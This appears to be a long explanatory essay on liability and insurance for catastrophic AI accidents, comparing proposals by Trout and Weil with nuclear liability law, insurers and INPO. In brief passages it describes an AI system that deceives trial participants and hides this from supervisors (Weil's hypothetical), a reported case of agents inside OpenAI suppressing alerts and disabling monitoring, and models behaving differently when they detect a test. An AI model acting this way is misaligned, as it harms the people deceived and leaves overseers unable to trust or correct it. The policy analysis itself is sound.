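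Lawsuits have a cost advantage over regulation when accidents are rare, because courts only have to act once somebody is hurt, while a regulator must pay its inspectors every year. But AI cases would need expensive experts. Even after Three Mile Island, when everyone knew which plant had failed, about 40 per cent of the insurers' spending went on legal and other expenses.

Developers' knowledge is therefore the best reason to rely on liability, and their limited assets and the difficulty of suing them are good reasons for regulation. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both is generally better than using either alone. A regulator that knows too little to write ideal rules can still set a minimum standard, and the threat of lawsuits gives companies with unusually dangerous products a reason to exceed it.

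### A $1 trillion loss and a $50 billion company

Even a very large developer could be judgment-proof. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. A safety measure that costs $80 million a year would halve that chance. It would prevent $500 million of expected damage a year, so it is worthwhile for society. But the developer can't lose more than $50 billion, so the measure would reduce its own expected losses by only $25 million a year, which is less than the measure costs.

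Now suppose the law makes the developer carry $200 billion of insurance and caps its liability at that amount. A fair premium, equal to the insurer's expected payout, would be $200 million a year, or $100 million with the safety measure. The developer saves $100 million by spending $80 million, so it buys the measure.

| Money at stake | Yearly saving from the measure | Worth $80 million a year? |
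|---|---|---|
| The whole loss, $1 trillion | $500 million | Yes |
| The developer's assets, $50 billion | $25 million | No |
| Its assets plus $20 billion of insurance | $35 million | No |
| $160 billion of insurance | $80 million | Break-even |
| $200 billion of insurance | $100 million | Yes |

This works only if the insurer can check that the developer has taken the measure and lowers the premium when it has. If the insurer charged the same premium either way, the developer would save nothing by taking the measure, and would have less reason to be careful than if it were uninsured.

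Developers would also struggle to find an insurer. Trout (2025) estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that no company has more than about $20 billion of commercial cover. Cover of $200 billion would equal about 18 per cent of the $1.1 trillion that American property and casualty insurers hold as a cushion against all their losses. Any cover that insurers could not provide would have to come from the government or from rival developers. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which rivals would together pay whatever a bankrupt developer could not.

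Whether AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. Trout asked which of them could pay $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets. It was less clear whether smaller companies could, because their main assets were software and skilled staff, who can leave for a competitor. This weakens Trout's earlier case for compulsory insurance, which relied partly on developers being unable to pay. Trout, who now works for a company that insures AI, puts more weight on other problems, such as overconfidence and the race for customers.

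Some of Trout's figures are out of date, including the estimate of about $2 billion for Anthropic's annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). But Anthropic also reported an operating loss and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, so its revenue is a poor guide to what victims could collect. A $1 trillion loss to victims would still exceed the net assets of any company Trout examined.

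### Trout's rule for the largest accidents

Trout's 2024 proposal would leave ordinary AI accidents to existing law and create a special rule for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the threat involved (such as a biological weapon) or damage to critical infrastructure. The developer alone would be liable to outsiders, regardless of fault and up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance.

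Trout wants strict liability because the developer can usually reduce the risk most cheaply. A hospital can choose how to use a model, but it can't retrain the model and knows little about how the developer built it. The more a model acts on its own, the less its user can do to reduce the risk. The developer also exposes the public to a much greater danger than the public poses to it. The developer could still defend itself by showing that a claimant had wrongly caused the harm or failed to limit the damage, but not by showing that it had been careful.

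Exclusive liability would channel all claims to the developer, as the nuclear treaties channel them to the operator. One accident would then trigger only the developer's policy, rather than those of dozens of cloud companies, deployers and suppliers as well, so insurers could offer the developer more cover.

The main reason for the liability cap is that insurers will not promise to pay an unlimited amount. Trout adds that developers have much to offer society and that very high premiums would keep some from operating. He gives $200 billion as a possible cap, above which he expects more liability to make companies do less AI work rather than work more carefully.

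The compulsory insurance would make developers pay a yearly premium for a distant danger. Cautious and reckless developers alike would have to buy it, so insurers would not be left with only the riskiest customers. Trout also hopes insurers would press developers to improve safety, as they have in the nuclear industry.

The definition includes near misses. An AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would probably qualify, although the NRC did not class the actual accident as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify, because that depends on how easily it could have become a catastrophe. Trout leaves the exact criteria open, and lawyers would dispute them.

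Yet a near miss would cost the developer little. If a malfunction did $5 million of damage but could easily have done $500 billion, the developer would owe only $5 million. This problem motivates Weil's proposal.

### Weil's punitive damages

Courts normally award compensatory damages, which cover what the victim lost, and sometimes add punitive damages to punish or deter very bad conduct. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using punitive damages to make developers pay for the risk of catastrophes too large to compensate. If a developer's system did limited harm in a way that could have been much worse, the developer would pay for the risk it took as well as the harm.

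Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug badly injures 100 participants, who each lose $100,000. The jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion in damage on average. The expected damage was therefore $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

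The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

S is one claimant's punitive damages. N is the expected harm too large to compensate, here $2 billion. C_P is the claimant's own loss and C_T is all the harm that courts can compensate, so C_P/C_T is the claimant's share, here 1 in 100. E_P measures how closely the claimant's kind of injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, E_P is 1, and if they cut the risk by only 10 per cent, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average of this measure across all the injuries.

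Suppose the same system had also overcharged the drug company's customers by $10 million through a billing error unrelated to the catastrophic risk. C_T would double to $20 million, but E_A would fall to 0.5 because half the harm would have a link of zero. Each trial participant would still get $20 million in punitive damages ($2 billion × 1/200 × 2), and the overcharged customers would get none. The developer would therefore gain little by fixing the billing error but not the deception.

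To estimate N, Weil would have experts test whether the model could cause particular catastrophes and how likely it was to do so. If there was a 10 per cent chance that the model could disable a power grid, and a 1 per cent chance that it would if it could, the combined chance would be 1 in 1,000. A blackout costing $500 billion would then add $500 million to N. The jury would have to judge the risk based on what the developer knew, or should have known, when it trained or released the model.

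American law does not currently allow awards like these. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove after most AI accidents. State courts or legislatures could change that requirement. The US Constitution also limits the size of awards. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few of them should be more than a single-digit multiple of the compensatory damages, and in the drug trial the multiple is 200.

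Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises this constitutional problem and three others. Smaller harms that reliably indicate a catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Courts would produce inconsistent estimates from limited information. Developers would also be so unsure what to fix that they might prefer to spend the money on lawyers. Trout instead proposes a compulsory government fee on large training runs, based on experts' estimates of the risk.

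Weil answers that every policy on AI risk needs an estimate of the danger, even if nobody writes it down. A jury makes its estimate later than a regulator does and can learn from the way the system failed. In the interview with Filan, he added that juries need not be precise, because developers will expect to pay roughly the right amount as long as juries don't consistently guess too high or too low.

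The proposal also depends on dangerous systems causing smaller accidents first, and Weil accepts that it will not work well if such accidents are rare. He suggests measuring C_T by the harm a system has done. If only one in ten systems as dangerous as the one in the drug trial caused a smaller accident, a developer could expect to pay $200 million on average for a $2 billion risk. A court could correct for this by making the award ten times larger, but that would make the constitutional problem worse.

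Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without making catastrophes less likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this could happen and said it was why the formula gives so much weight to the link between preventing small accidents and preventing catastrophes. Nobody yet has a reliable way to measure that link, and Weil has asked AI safety researchers to develop one.

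The riskiest developers may be unable to pay the punitive damages. A 10 per cent chance of a $1 trillion loss would mean $100 billion in punitive damages, twice the assets of the company in the earlier example. Weil would therefore require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. He was still defending this combination of punitive damages and insurance in a February 2026 talk announced by Harvard University (2026). But California, where many frontier developers have their headquarters, does not allow companies to insure against punitive damages, because that would let them escape the punishment. The state would have to change that rule before insurance could cover these awards.

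### Proving that a model caused the harm

Even under strict liability, victims have to show what caused their loss. Reddy argues in a blog post that this is easier with a reactor than with an AI model, because the path from the failed plant to the damage is clear. A model's answers might contribute to a biological attack only through several further steps, and the attackers would also have read scientific papers, bought equipment and perhaps consulted other models.

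American courts usually ask whether the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant. Suppose a model raises attackers' chance of success from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. If the attack succeeds, the chance that the model made the difference is two in three, and the developer pays for all the harm. If the model had raised their chance from 2 per cent to 3 per cent, the chance that it made the difference would be one in three, and the developer would pay nothing. A developer could therefore increase many risks without ever owing damages.

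Victims of nuclear accidents face the same difficulty when they fall ill years later. If radiation raises someone's risk of dying from cancer from 20 to 21 per cent, and that person then dies of cancer, there is only about a 5 per cent chance that the radiation caused the death. Courts could deal with both problems by awarding damages in proportion to the chance that the defendant caused the harm. A developer with a one in three chance of having caused a $3 billion loss would then pay $1 billion. Some American states already do something similar when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery.

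AI developers can at least keep better evidence than nuclear operators. A company that sells access to its model can record every question and answer, whereas few people near Three Mile Island carried a radiation meter. The law could require developers to keep these records, and require courts to presume that the model caused the harm if the records are missing.

Records of a model's output may not settle who was at fault. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, look for lessons in nuclear power, aviation, health care and cybersecurity. They point out that courts have trouble separating a doctor's mistake from a model's malfunction when the doctor follows the model's bad advice, even though the doctor was there to check it. They want developers to document their training, tests and safety decisions from the start, along with any abilities they did not expect.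 Such records would help victims, and could also help a careful developer defend itself if liability depended on fault.

### Misuse, and who counts as the operator

Tran notes that under the nuclear treaties, an operator has to pay for damage even if terrorists attack its plant. Kierans and colleagues infer from nuclear practice that AI companies should remain responsible when other people misuse their systems. But misuse may be harder for an AI developer to prevent, because it may have hundreds of millions of users, whereas a plant's owner can protect a single site with fences and guards. Weil also doubts that developers can keep out hackers backed by a foreign government, and thinks they may need rules and direct help from their own government.

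Holding a developer liable for misuse makes most sense when people use the model through the developer's own service. The developer can then check customers' identities, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, and liability gives it a reason to improve these safeguards. It has far less control once another company runs its own copy of the model.

Filan asked Weil about a model that one company trains, a second fine-tunes and a third sells. Weil would let victims sue all three, with strict liability for any step that a judge considered abnormally dangerous. Suppose a court assigns 60 per cent of a $100 million loss to the developer and 20 per cent to each of the other two companies, which are both bankrupt. The victims could collect the full $100 million from the developer in some American states, but only its $60 million share in others.

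Trout would make the developer pay all the damages. This would be simple for victims, but the developer could have to pay for harm caused by a deployer that had removed the model's safeguards, or by one like the cyber firm that Colgan and colleagues imagined. Making the deployer pay instead would be fairer, but its money would run out much sooner.

Tran thinks it may be close to impossible in practice to decide who should be liable, because so many companies contribute to an AI product. Nuclear law places liability on large operators with expensive plants, while an AI deployer may be a start-up in a poor country. Even for reactors, Germany and Austria objected to the Paris Convention's rule because it makes the operator bear every loss, including losses caused by someone else's carelessness.

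A workable compromise would hold liable whoever runs the model and can switch it off. For most commercial use, that is the developer. A company that wanted to run its own copy of a closed model would have to prove it had enough insurance before receiving the weights. The developer could be liable if it handed them over without checking, much as a state might punish a fuel supplier for delivering to an unlicensed reactor.

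### Published weights and foreign victims

A developer that publishes its weights earns nothing from most users and has no record of what they do. Strict liability would still make it liable for a disaster years later. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a biological weapon. Insurers would find this risk almost impossible to price, so compulsory insurance could stop commercial developers from openly releasing the most capable models.

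People who fear misuse might welcome that. But outside researchers would lose a useful way to study AI safety, since they can examine an open model much more closely than a closed one. Kierans and colleagues, one of whom works at Hugging Face, want the law to support open safety research but also to hold developers responsible for releasing models with predictably dangerous abilities.

Some effects of open models are too indirect for any lawsuit. Weil gives the example of a Chinese company that learns from Meta's model and catches up, which leads OpenAI to rush out something harmful. No court would make Meta pay for that harm. Weil takes this as a reason to regulate some open releases directly, although he wants to rely mainly on liability in other cases.

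National borders also complicate liability. Tran describes a firm in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients can sue the local firm, but it is unclear what the American developer owes them. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, and even that small case raised the question of which country's law applied. The nuclear treaties avoid this problem by sending claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. An AI accident may have no single location, because a company can train a model in one country, run it in a second and harm people in a third.

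International compensation funds might help victims whom courts cannot. Tran cites the fund set up during the COVID-19 pandemic by the World Health Organization and its partners, which paid people seriously injured by certain vaccines without requiring proof of fault. But governments wanted everyone vaccinated, whereas AI companies mostly work for their own profit, so taxpayers may object to covering the losses they cause. Tran also expects rivalry between the United States and China to hinder an international fund. A treaty that left out either country would not cover many of the most capable models.

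### Would a cap make developers reckless?

In the example of the $1 trillion loss, a $200 billion cap means the developer would pay for only a fifth of the damage, so halving the risk would save it $100 million in expected liability. It would spend $80 million on the safety measure but reject an equally effective one that cost $150 million, even though that measure would prevent $500 million of expected damage.

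Like defenders of the nuclear cap, Trout replies that bankruptcy limits what a company pays anyway. A cap of $200 billion, backed by insurance, makes a company worth $50 billion pay four times as much as it otherwise could. This answer is good for a company of that size but weaker for one with $400 billion in assets, which could lose twice the cap if its liability were uncapped and so would have more reason to be careful.

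Weil and Trout also disagree about what liability should do. Weil argues that a cap makes sense only if the main purpose is to compensate victims, and he thinks AI liability should mainly prevent catastrophes. Trout worries that liability above $200 billion would reduce AI development without making it any safer. Weil thinks less development may be the right result. If a developer thinks a release has a one in a million chance of ending human life, Weil wants the developer to wait until there are better ways to check the risk.

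The cap on nuclear liability also comes with strict licensing, which the US Supreme Court relied on when it upheld the cap. Weil doubts that rules could protect the public from AI in the same way, because nobody knows how to make every AI system safe enough, whereas regulators know how to do this for reactors.

Kierans and colleagues would limit the liability cap to developers that pass a federal safety certification. This could persuade companies to accept inspections they might otherwise resist. The incentive would work only if the certification was hard to get, and developers have had trouble producing the evidence a demanding inspector would need.

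### The law in December 2026

No country has an AI version of the nuclear liability system. In the United States, people harmed by AI mostly have to rely on general state law, such as negligence, which requires proof of carelessness, and product liability, which covers defective products. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that the law should treat frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where people must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Courts could in principle extend that rule to AI without a new statute, but developers wouldn't know whether it applied to them until a court ruled.

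Negligence law may already be stricter than developers expect. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court thought a reasonable owner would have installed one, since it cost little compared with the cargo. Kierans and colleagues conclude that courts could likewise judge AI developers against the voluntary guidance of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found that many developers did not appear to have a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk, which the guidance suggests having. A developer could answer that the guidance lets companies choose the parts that suit them.

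Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted on its own. They can still dispute that they were careless or that the system caused the harm. SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, does not give accident victims a new right to sue. A 2025 Rhode Island bill was closer to the nuclear rule and would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using their models.

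Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would move federal law in opposite directions, and both are still proposals. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue the developers in federal court. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when doctors, lawyers or other professionals make mistakes while using AI tools, as long as the developers publish certain information about the tools. Neither bill would make insurance compulsory or create an industry fund for catastrophes.

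Congress could also override state law, which lawyers call preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI rules, which would have blocked liability rules written specifically for AI but left general law alone. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and SB 53 is still in force. Weil wants any federal safety law to state clearly that victims can still sue under state law. Otherwise, a developer might argue that following the federal rules protected it from having to pay.

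The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Companies are liable for defective products even if they were careful, and the directive sets no cap on their liability. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If a product's complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove that it was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume either or both once the victim shows that they are likely.

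The directive still leaves large gaps. It covers death, injury and damage to private property or data, but only individuals can claim, so a company like Hugging Face could not. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. In most countries a company can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter for AI models, whose developers often discover new abilities only after release.

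In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that a company was at fault. Courts could have ordered companies to hand over documents about high-risk AI systems, and could have presumed that a company had broken its duty of care if it refused. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025, so companies harmed by AI, and individuals whose losses the Product Liability Directive does not cover, must rely mainly on the ordinary law of each country.

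### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta says this makes OpenAI a "public nuisance", the legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the whole community. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

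The case will show how much a state can do with laws written before AI. California cities and counties have used public nuisance law against a whole industry before. They sued makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after courts found that they had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta will probably also need to show what OpenAI knew. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

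OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the break-in. The tugboat ruling suggests that pointing to other labs may not help OpenAI much, because a whole industry can be careless at once. But it could still persuade a judge that no reasonable precaution was available.

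A lawsuit by the state avoids one of the problems Shavell identified, that victims may not sue. But it lacks the insured compensation that nuclear liability law provides for people near a damaged plant. Bonta has asked only for changes and profits, so Hugging Face would have to bring its own case to recover its losses, and OpenAI would not have to insure against a larger accident. If Bonta wins, a judge without technical staff could end up supervising safety at OpenAI but not at its competitors.

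The lawsuit may also make developers less open. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. If such reports become evidence of fault, a company's lawyers may advise it to investigate less or write less down. Strict liability would reduce this problem, because a developer would owe the same compensation whether or not it had known about the danger.

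## Would insurers and rival firms enforce safety?

Strict liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but insurance can remove much of that reason because the insurer pays for the accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer can counter it by inspecting its customers, charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. The NRC, the operators' insurers and an institute run by the industry all inspect American nuclear plants. Cristian Trout argues that insurers would police AI developers in a similar way if the law made developers buy cover for catastrophes. So far nobody sells that cover in the amounts a catastrophe would require.

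### How insurers price a meltdown

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is a pool that ordinary insurance companies set up in 1956 to share a risk none of them wanted to take alone. According to the NRC, it is the only pool that sells the $500 million of liability cover each nuclear site must have. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) insures the plants themselves, including the cost of cleaning up after an accident. NEIL is a mutual, meaning its policyholders own it. It returns surplus money to them, so one member's accident leaves less for all the others.

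A car insurer sets premiums from millions of past claims, but ANI has had only one large accident to learn from, Three Mile Island, so its engineers have to study how a loss could happen. In a 2026 episode of *The Atomic Effect*, a podcast from the insurance broker WTW, the ANI engineer Seth Breitmaier said they examine fire protection, waste handling, monitoring of groundwater and radioactive releases, worker protection, and emergency plans. ANI uses its inspections to give each site an engineering rating, which can add a surcharge to the premium. The number of people living nearby also affects the premium, and expensive property nearby, such as a data centre, can too.

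ANI puts about 75 per cent of each premium into a reserve for losses and related expenses only. After ten years it returns part of that money, and the amount depends on the whole industry's record. The average site pays about $1.5 million a year for $500 million of cover, which would be a fair price if ANI expected to pay out in full about once in 330 years. If ANI later returned the whole reserved share, the site's net cost would be $375,000 a year, a fair price for one full payout in about 1,300 years.

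Trout reports that a 1981 study used premiums to infer the accident rate insurers were charging for. It found a rate of one case of serious core damage in 400 reactor-years, whereas the NRC's 1975 study had estimated one in 20,000. Trout cites a later review of actual events as evidence that the insurers were closer. That was true of American experience at the time, since the Three Mile Island meltdown happened when the country's reactors had run for only several hundred reactor-years. Worldwide, five reactors have been damaged in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 4,000. By that measure, the insurers' rate was ten times too high and the NRC's was five times too low. Premiums also cover the insurer's costs, profit and a margin for uncertainty, so they overstate the accident rate the insurer expects.

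Citing research by John Gudgel, Trout also reports that ANI's engineering ratings tend to agree with the NRC's findings and with a safety index that the industry mostly keeps private. So ANI's inspectors can probably tell a good plant from a bad one. It is less clear that ANI's surcharges change operators' behaviour much. A 50 per cent surcharge would cost the average site $750,000 a year, while a large reactor sells hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of electricity. The threat of losing cover matters more, because an operator without insurance cannot keep its licence.

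Breitmaier said that ANI's engineers inspect plants both to make claims less likely and to be sure "we can defend a claim if it arises". Good records of workers' radiation doses help with both. But a liability insurer profits from defeating a valid claim as well as from preventing an injury, which is one of the main reasons some scholars doubt that insurers make good regulators.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

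Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, because they feared that another accident anywhere would put them all out of business. Every company that runs an American power reactor belongs to it. About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff on loan from other plants spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching crews work and testing them in a simulator. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

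INPO does not publish these grades, but at a private meeting each year its president shows rival chief executives how every plant has done. The head of a badly run plant has to sit among colleagues whose businesses that plant endangers. INPO also collects reports of near misses and sends the lessons to every plant, which nobody did in 1977 when the valve stuck open at Davis-Besse.

INPO has no legal power to punish a member, but NEIL insures only INPO members and considers INPO's inspections when setting premiums. According to the NRC, NEIL is the only company now selling the on-site insurance that every plant must have. An operator that left INPO would therefore have trouble staying in business. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* says that ANI inspects plants independently but keeps in touch with INPO and the NRC to avoid duplicating their work.

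In *Hostages of Each Other* (1996), the political scientist Joseph Rees described INPO's hardest case, the Peach Bottom plant, which the NRC shut down in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO had warned Philadelphia Electric's managers about the plant for years, without much effect. After the shutdown, it took the exceptional step of giving those warnings to the company's board and the NRC. The chief operating officer and the chief executive both left in early 1988. Trout, citing Rees, credits INPO with orchestrating their removal.

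The case shows that an industry body can force out the head of a large company, but it also shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. INPO's private warnings had failed while the plant was running, and it went to the board only after the NRC had shut down both reactors. Trout accepts this, and cites research suggesting that self-regulation in the nuclear industry lasts only while the government might step in.

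Pressure from other companies can also work against safety, because companies that share a reputation can protect it by keeping quiet about accidents as well as by preventing them. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to emerge in court. According to Trout, the two sides then settled abruptly because other plant owners wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

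### Did plants become safer?

American reactors ran much better after INPO's founding. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the mid-1990s. Reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible electricity in 1980 and about 90 per cent in the early 2000s. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979.

It is hard to know how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. In the same years the NRC ordered changes to control rooms, emergency equipment and training, and stationed its own inspectors at every plant. Companies that were good at running reactors also bought plants from companies that were not. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that this consolidation and the deregulation of electricity markets had raised reactors' output by about 10 per cent.

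INPO and the insurers also failed at times. Davis-Besse's owner belonged to INPO and had insurance from both ANI and NEIL while acid was eating through the lid of its reactor. INPO most likely still made plants safer, though nobody has shown by how much. It spread warnings that operators had previously missed and gave chief executives a personal reason to act on them.

Sceptics of insurance similarly point out that ANI had insured and inspected plants for two decades before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Trout thinks they "have a point", and suggests that mutuals like NEIL police their customers better than investor-owned insurers do. That may be right, but NEIL started at the same time as INPO and the NRC's new rules, so its effect on safety is hard to separate from theirs.

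### Insurers as private regulators

Trout argues that an insurer of rare disasters cannot wait for claims to show which customers are dangerous, because the first claim might ruin it. It therefore has to hire experts, model the risk and inspect its customers. A sole insurer also gains from paying for safety research and lobbying for stricter rules, since no competitor can copy its work and undercut it. If cover is also compulsory, customers cannot avoid strict inspections by dropping their insurance.

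In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz make the case against relying on insurers to enforce safety. If an insurer spends $10 million working out how its customers could prevent fires, rivals with no research to pay for can offer those safer customers lower premiums. Insurers who foresee this do less research. In a new market, insurers may also underprice policies to win customers. Some teach customers to meet requirements only on paper or to keep damaging information out of their files, which reduces payouts without making anyone safer. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that mutuals and specialised insurers can do better.

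Trout replies that these obstacles mostly disappear when one specialised insurer sells compulsory cover for catastrophes. This is persuasive in theory, but each condition it relies on is hard to meet for AI.

The first is a single pool. The largest AI companies could avoid joining one by insuring themselves through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Trout would forbid this. Under the 2025 version of the proposal, a few frontier developers would each need at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes from an insurer with a strong credit rating. Lawmakers would encourage the developers to form a mutual and threaten to make insurance companies form a pool if the developers did not.

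A mutual insurer with only a few members could watch each one closely, but it could not spread losses widely. American reactor owners would divide a large loss among 95 reactors, whereas five AI developers would each have to pay $2 billion of a $10 billion loss. A flaw in a technique they all used could also cause losses at several of them at once.

Compulsory cover is the easiest condition to meet, although no country requires it yet. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. Trout expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. If a mutual charged 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which Anthropic could afford but a start-up with sales of $100 million could not. Trout therefore suggests that smaller developers could carry less.

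Insurers already compete to sell small AI policies, and Abraham and Schwarcz's worries apply fully to that market. Hardly any coverage is available for large catastrophes, so there is little competition to sell it, and Trout's plan would create a monopoly. But under fault-based liability, which still governs most AI accidents in the United States, courts often judge carelessness by comparing a company with its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry can therefore save money by keeping standards low, so Trout also wants strict liability.

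The hardest condition to meet is that experts can model the risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) tests AI against criteria that the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner published in 1982. Among other things, losses should be accidental, the largest possible loss should have a limit, and the premium should suit both insurer and customer. A nuclear insurer can at least describe the accident it is covering. In Trout's review of past catastrophes, insurers did fairly well with dangers they had anticipated and very badly with those they had not. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers included terrorism in ordinary policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, Chicago's O'Hare airport paid more than 275 times as much as before for each dollar of cover.

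Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one, since cyber insurers already struggle to tell which of their customers are secure. Trout answers that insurers could set premiums by a company's size and line of business, and refuse to cover companies that lack basic protections. Pricing by size would make developers do less AI work, but it would not reward the careful ones. Insurers could also use the results of tests on models, as they use inspections of reactors. But if models behave differently when they detect a test, a dangerous model could score well and its developer could get a discount.

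### What AI insurance covers now

Most insurance against AI accidents is what insurers call silent cover, which they never meant to sell. A company's general liability or cyber policy may not mention AI, and courts usually read an unclear policy in the customer's favour. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, however, only one business in five had a mature system for governing AI agents.

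Insurers have begun to correct this by excluding AI. In 2025 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, announced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Start-ups such as Armilla and Testudo, and older companies such as Munich Re and Chubb, sell policies that explicitly cover some AI failures. These policies cover small and medium-sized accidents, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information. Ordinary policies almost always exclude war and the failure of critical infrastructure, so the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

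Some insurers hope to do for AI what their industry did for electricity. In 1894, insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment and wrote safety standards for it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, sells insurance for AI agents and has its own standard for those agents. Trout and colleagues want independent auditors to check companies against such standards, and insurers to share records of AI incidents. They think insurers could provide cover in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate. The paper's contributors include employees of insurers and brokers, who would gain from a larger market but are also well placed to know what their companies might sell.

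The sums involved differ enormously:

| Amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $500 million | ANI's liability cover for one nuclear site, and roughly the point above which Trout expects insurers to refuse AI catastrophe cover |
| $2 billion | Trout's suggested minimum for a frontier developer |
| $3 billion | Insured losses from NotPetya, a cyberattack in 2017 |
| $32.5 billion | Insured losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001 |
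| $100 billion | Direct damage in an AI catastrophe that Trout and colleagues consider |

A $2 billion policy would pay 2 per cent of a $100 billion loss. Trout and colleagues warn that such a loss could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and alarmed insurers withdrew cover. More than 80 per cent of business deployments depend on three model providers, so one faulty model could lead to claims from thousands of companies at once. The paper advises insurers to exclude that risk for now. This is sensible for insurers, but it excludes one of the accidents a government would most want insured.

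Nuclear insurers have not solved this problem either. After nearly sixty years of experience, they were offering slightly less private liability cover than in 1960. According to NRC figures, the cover available in 1960 was worth $518 million in 2019 prices, and the $450 million available from 2017 was worth $469 million.

### A government backstop

Trout proposes a compulsory fee on large training runs. In return, the government would promise to pay for catastrophic losses that no insurer will cover. If experts estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a run would cause a $1 trillion disaster, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million. For a disaster that left nobody to compensate, the fee would work only as a tax on risk.

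The government used to charge nuclear operators for a similar promise, but it based the fee on a plant's maximum power. A careful operator paid as much as a careless one with the same reactor. To estimate the danger better, Trout would survey experts, including the developers themselves, and pay them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

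score = ln (actual share giving the answer / predicted share)

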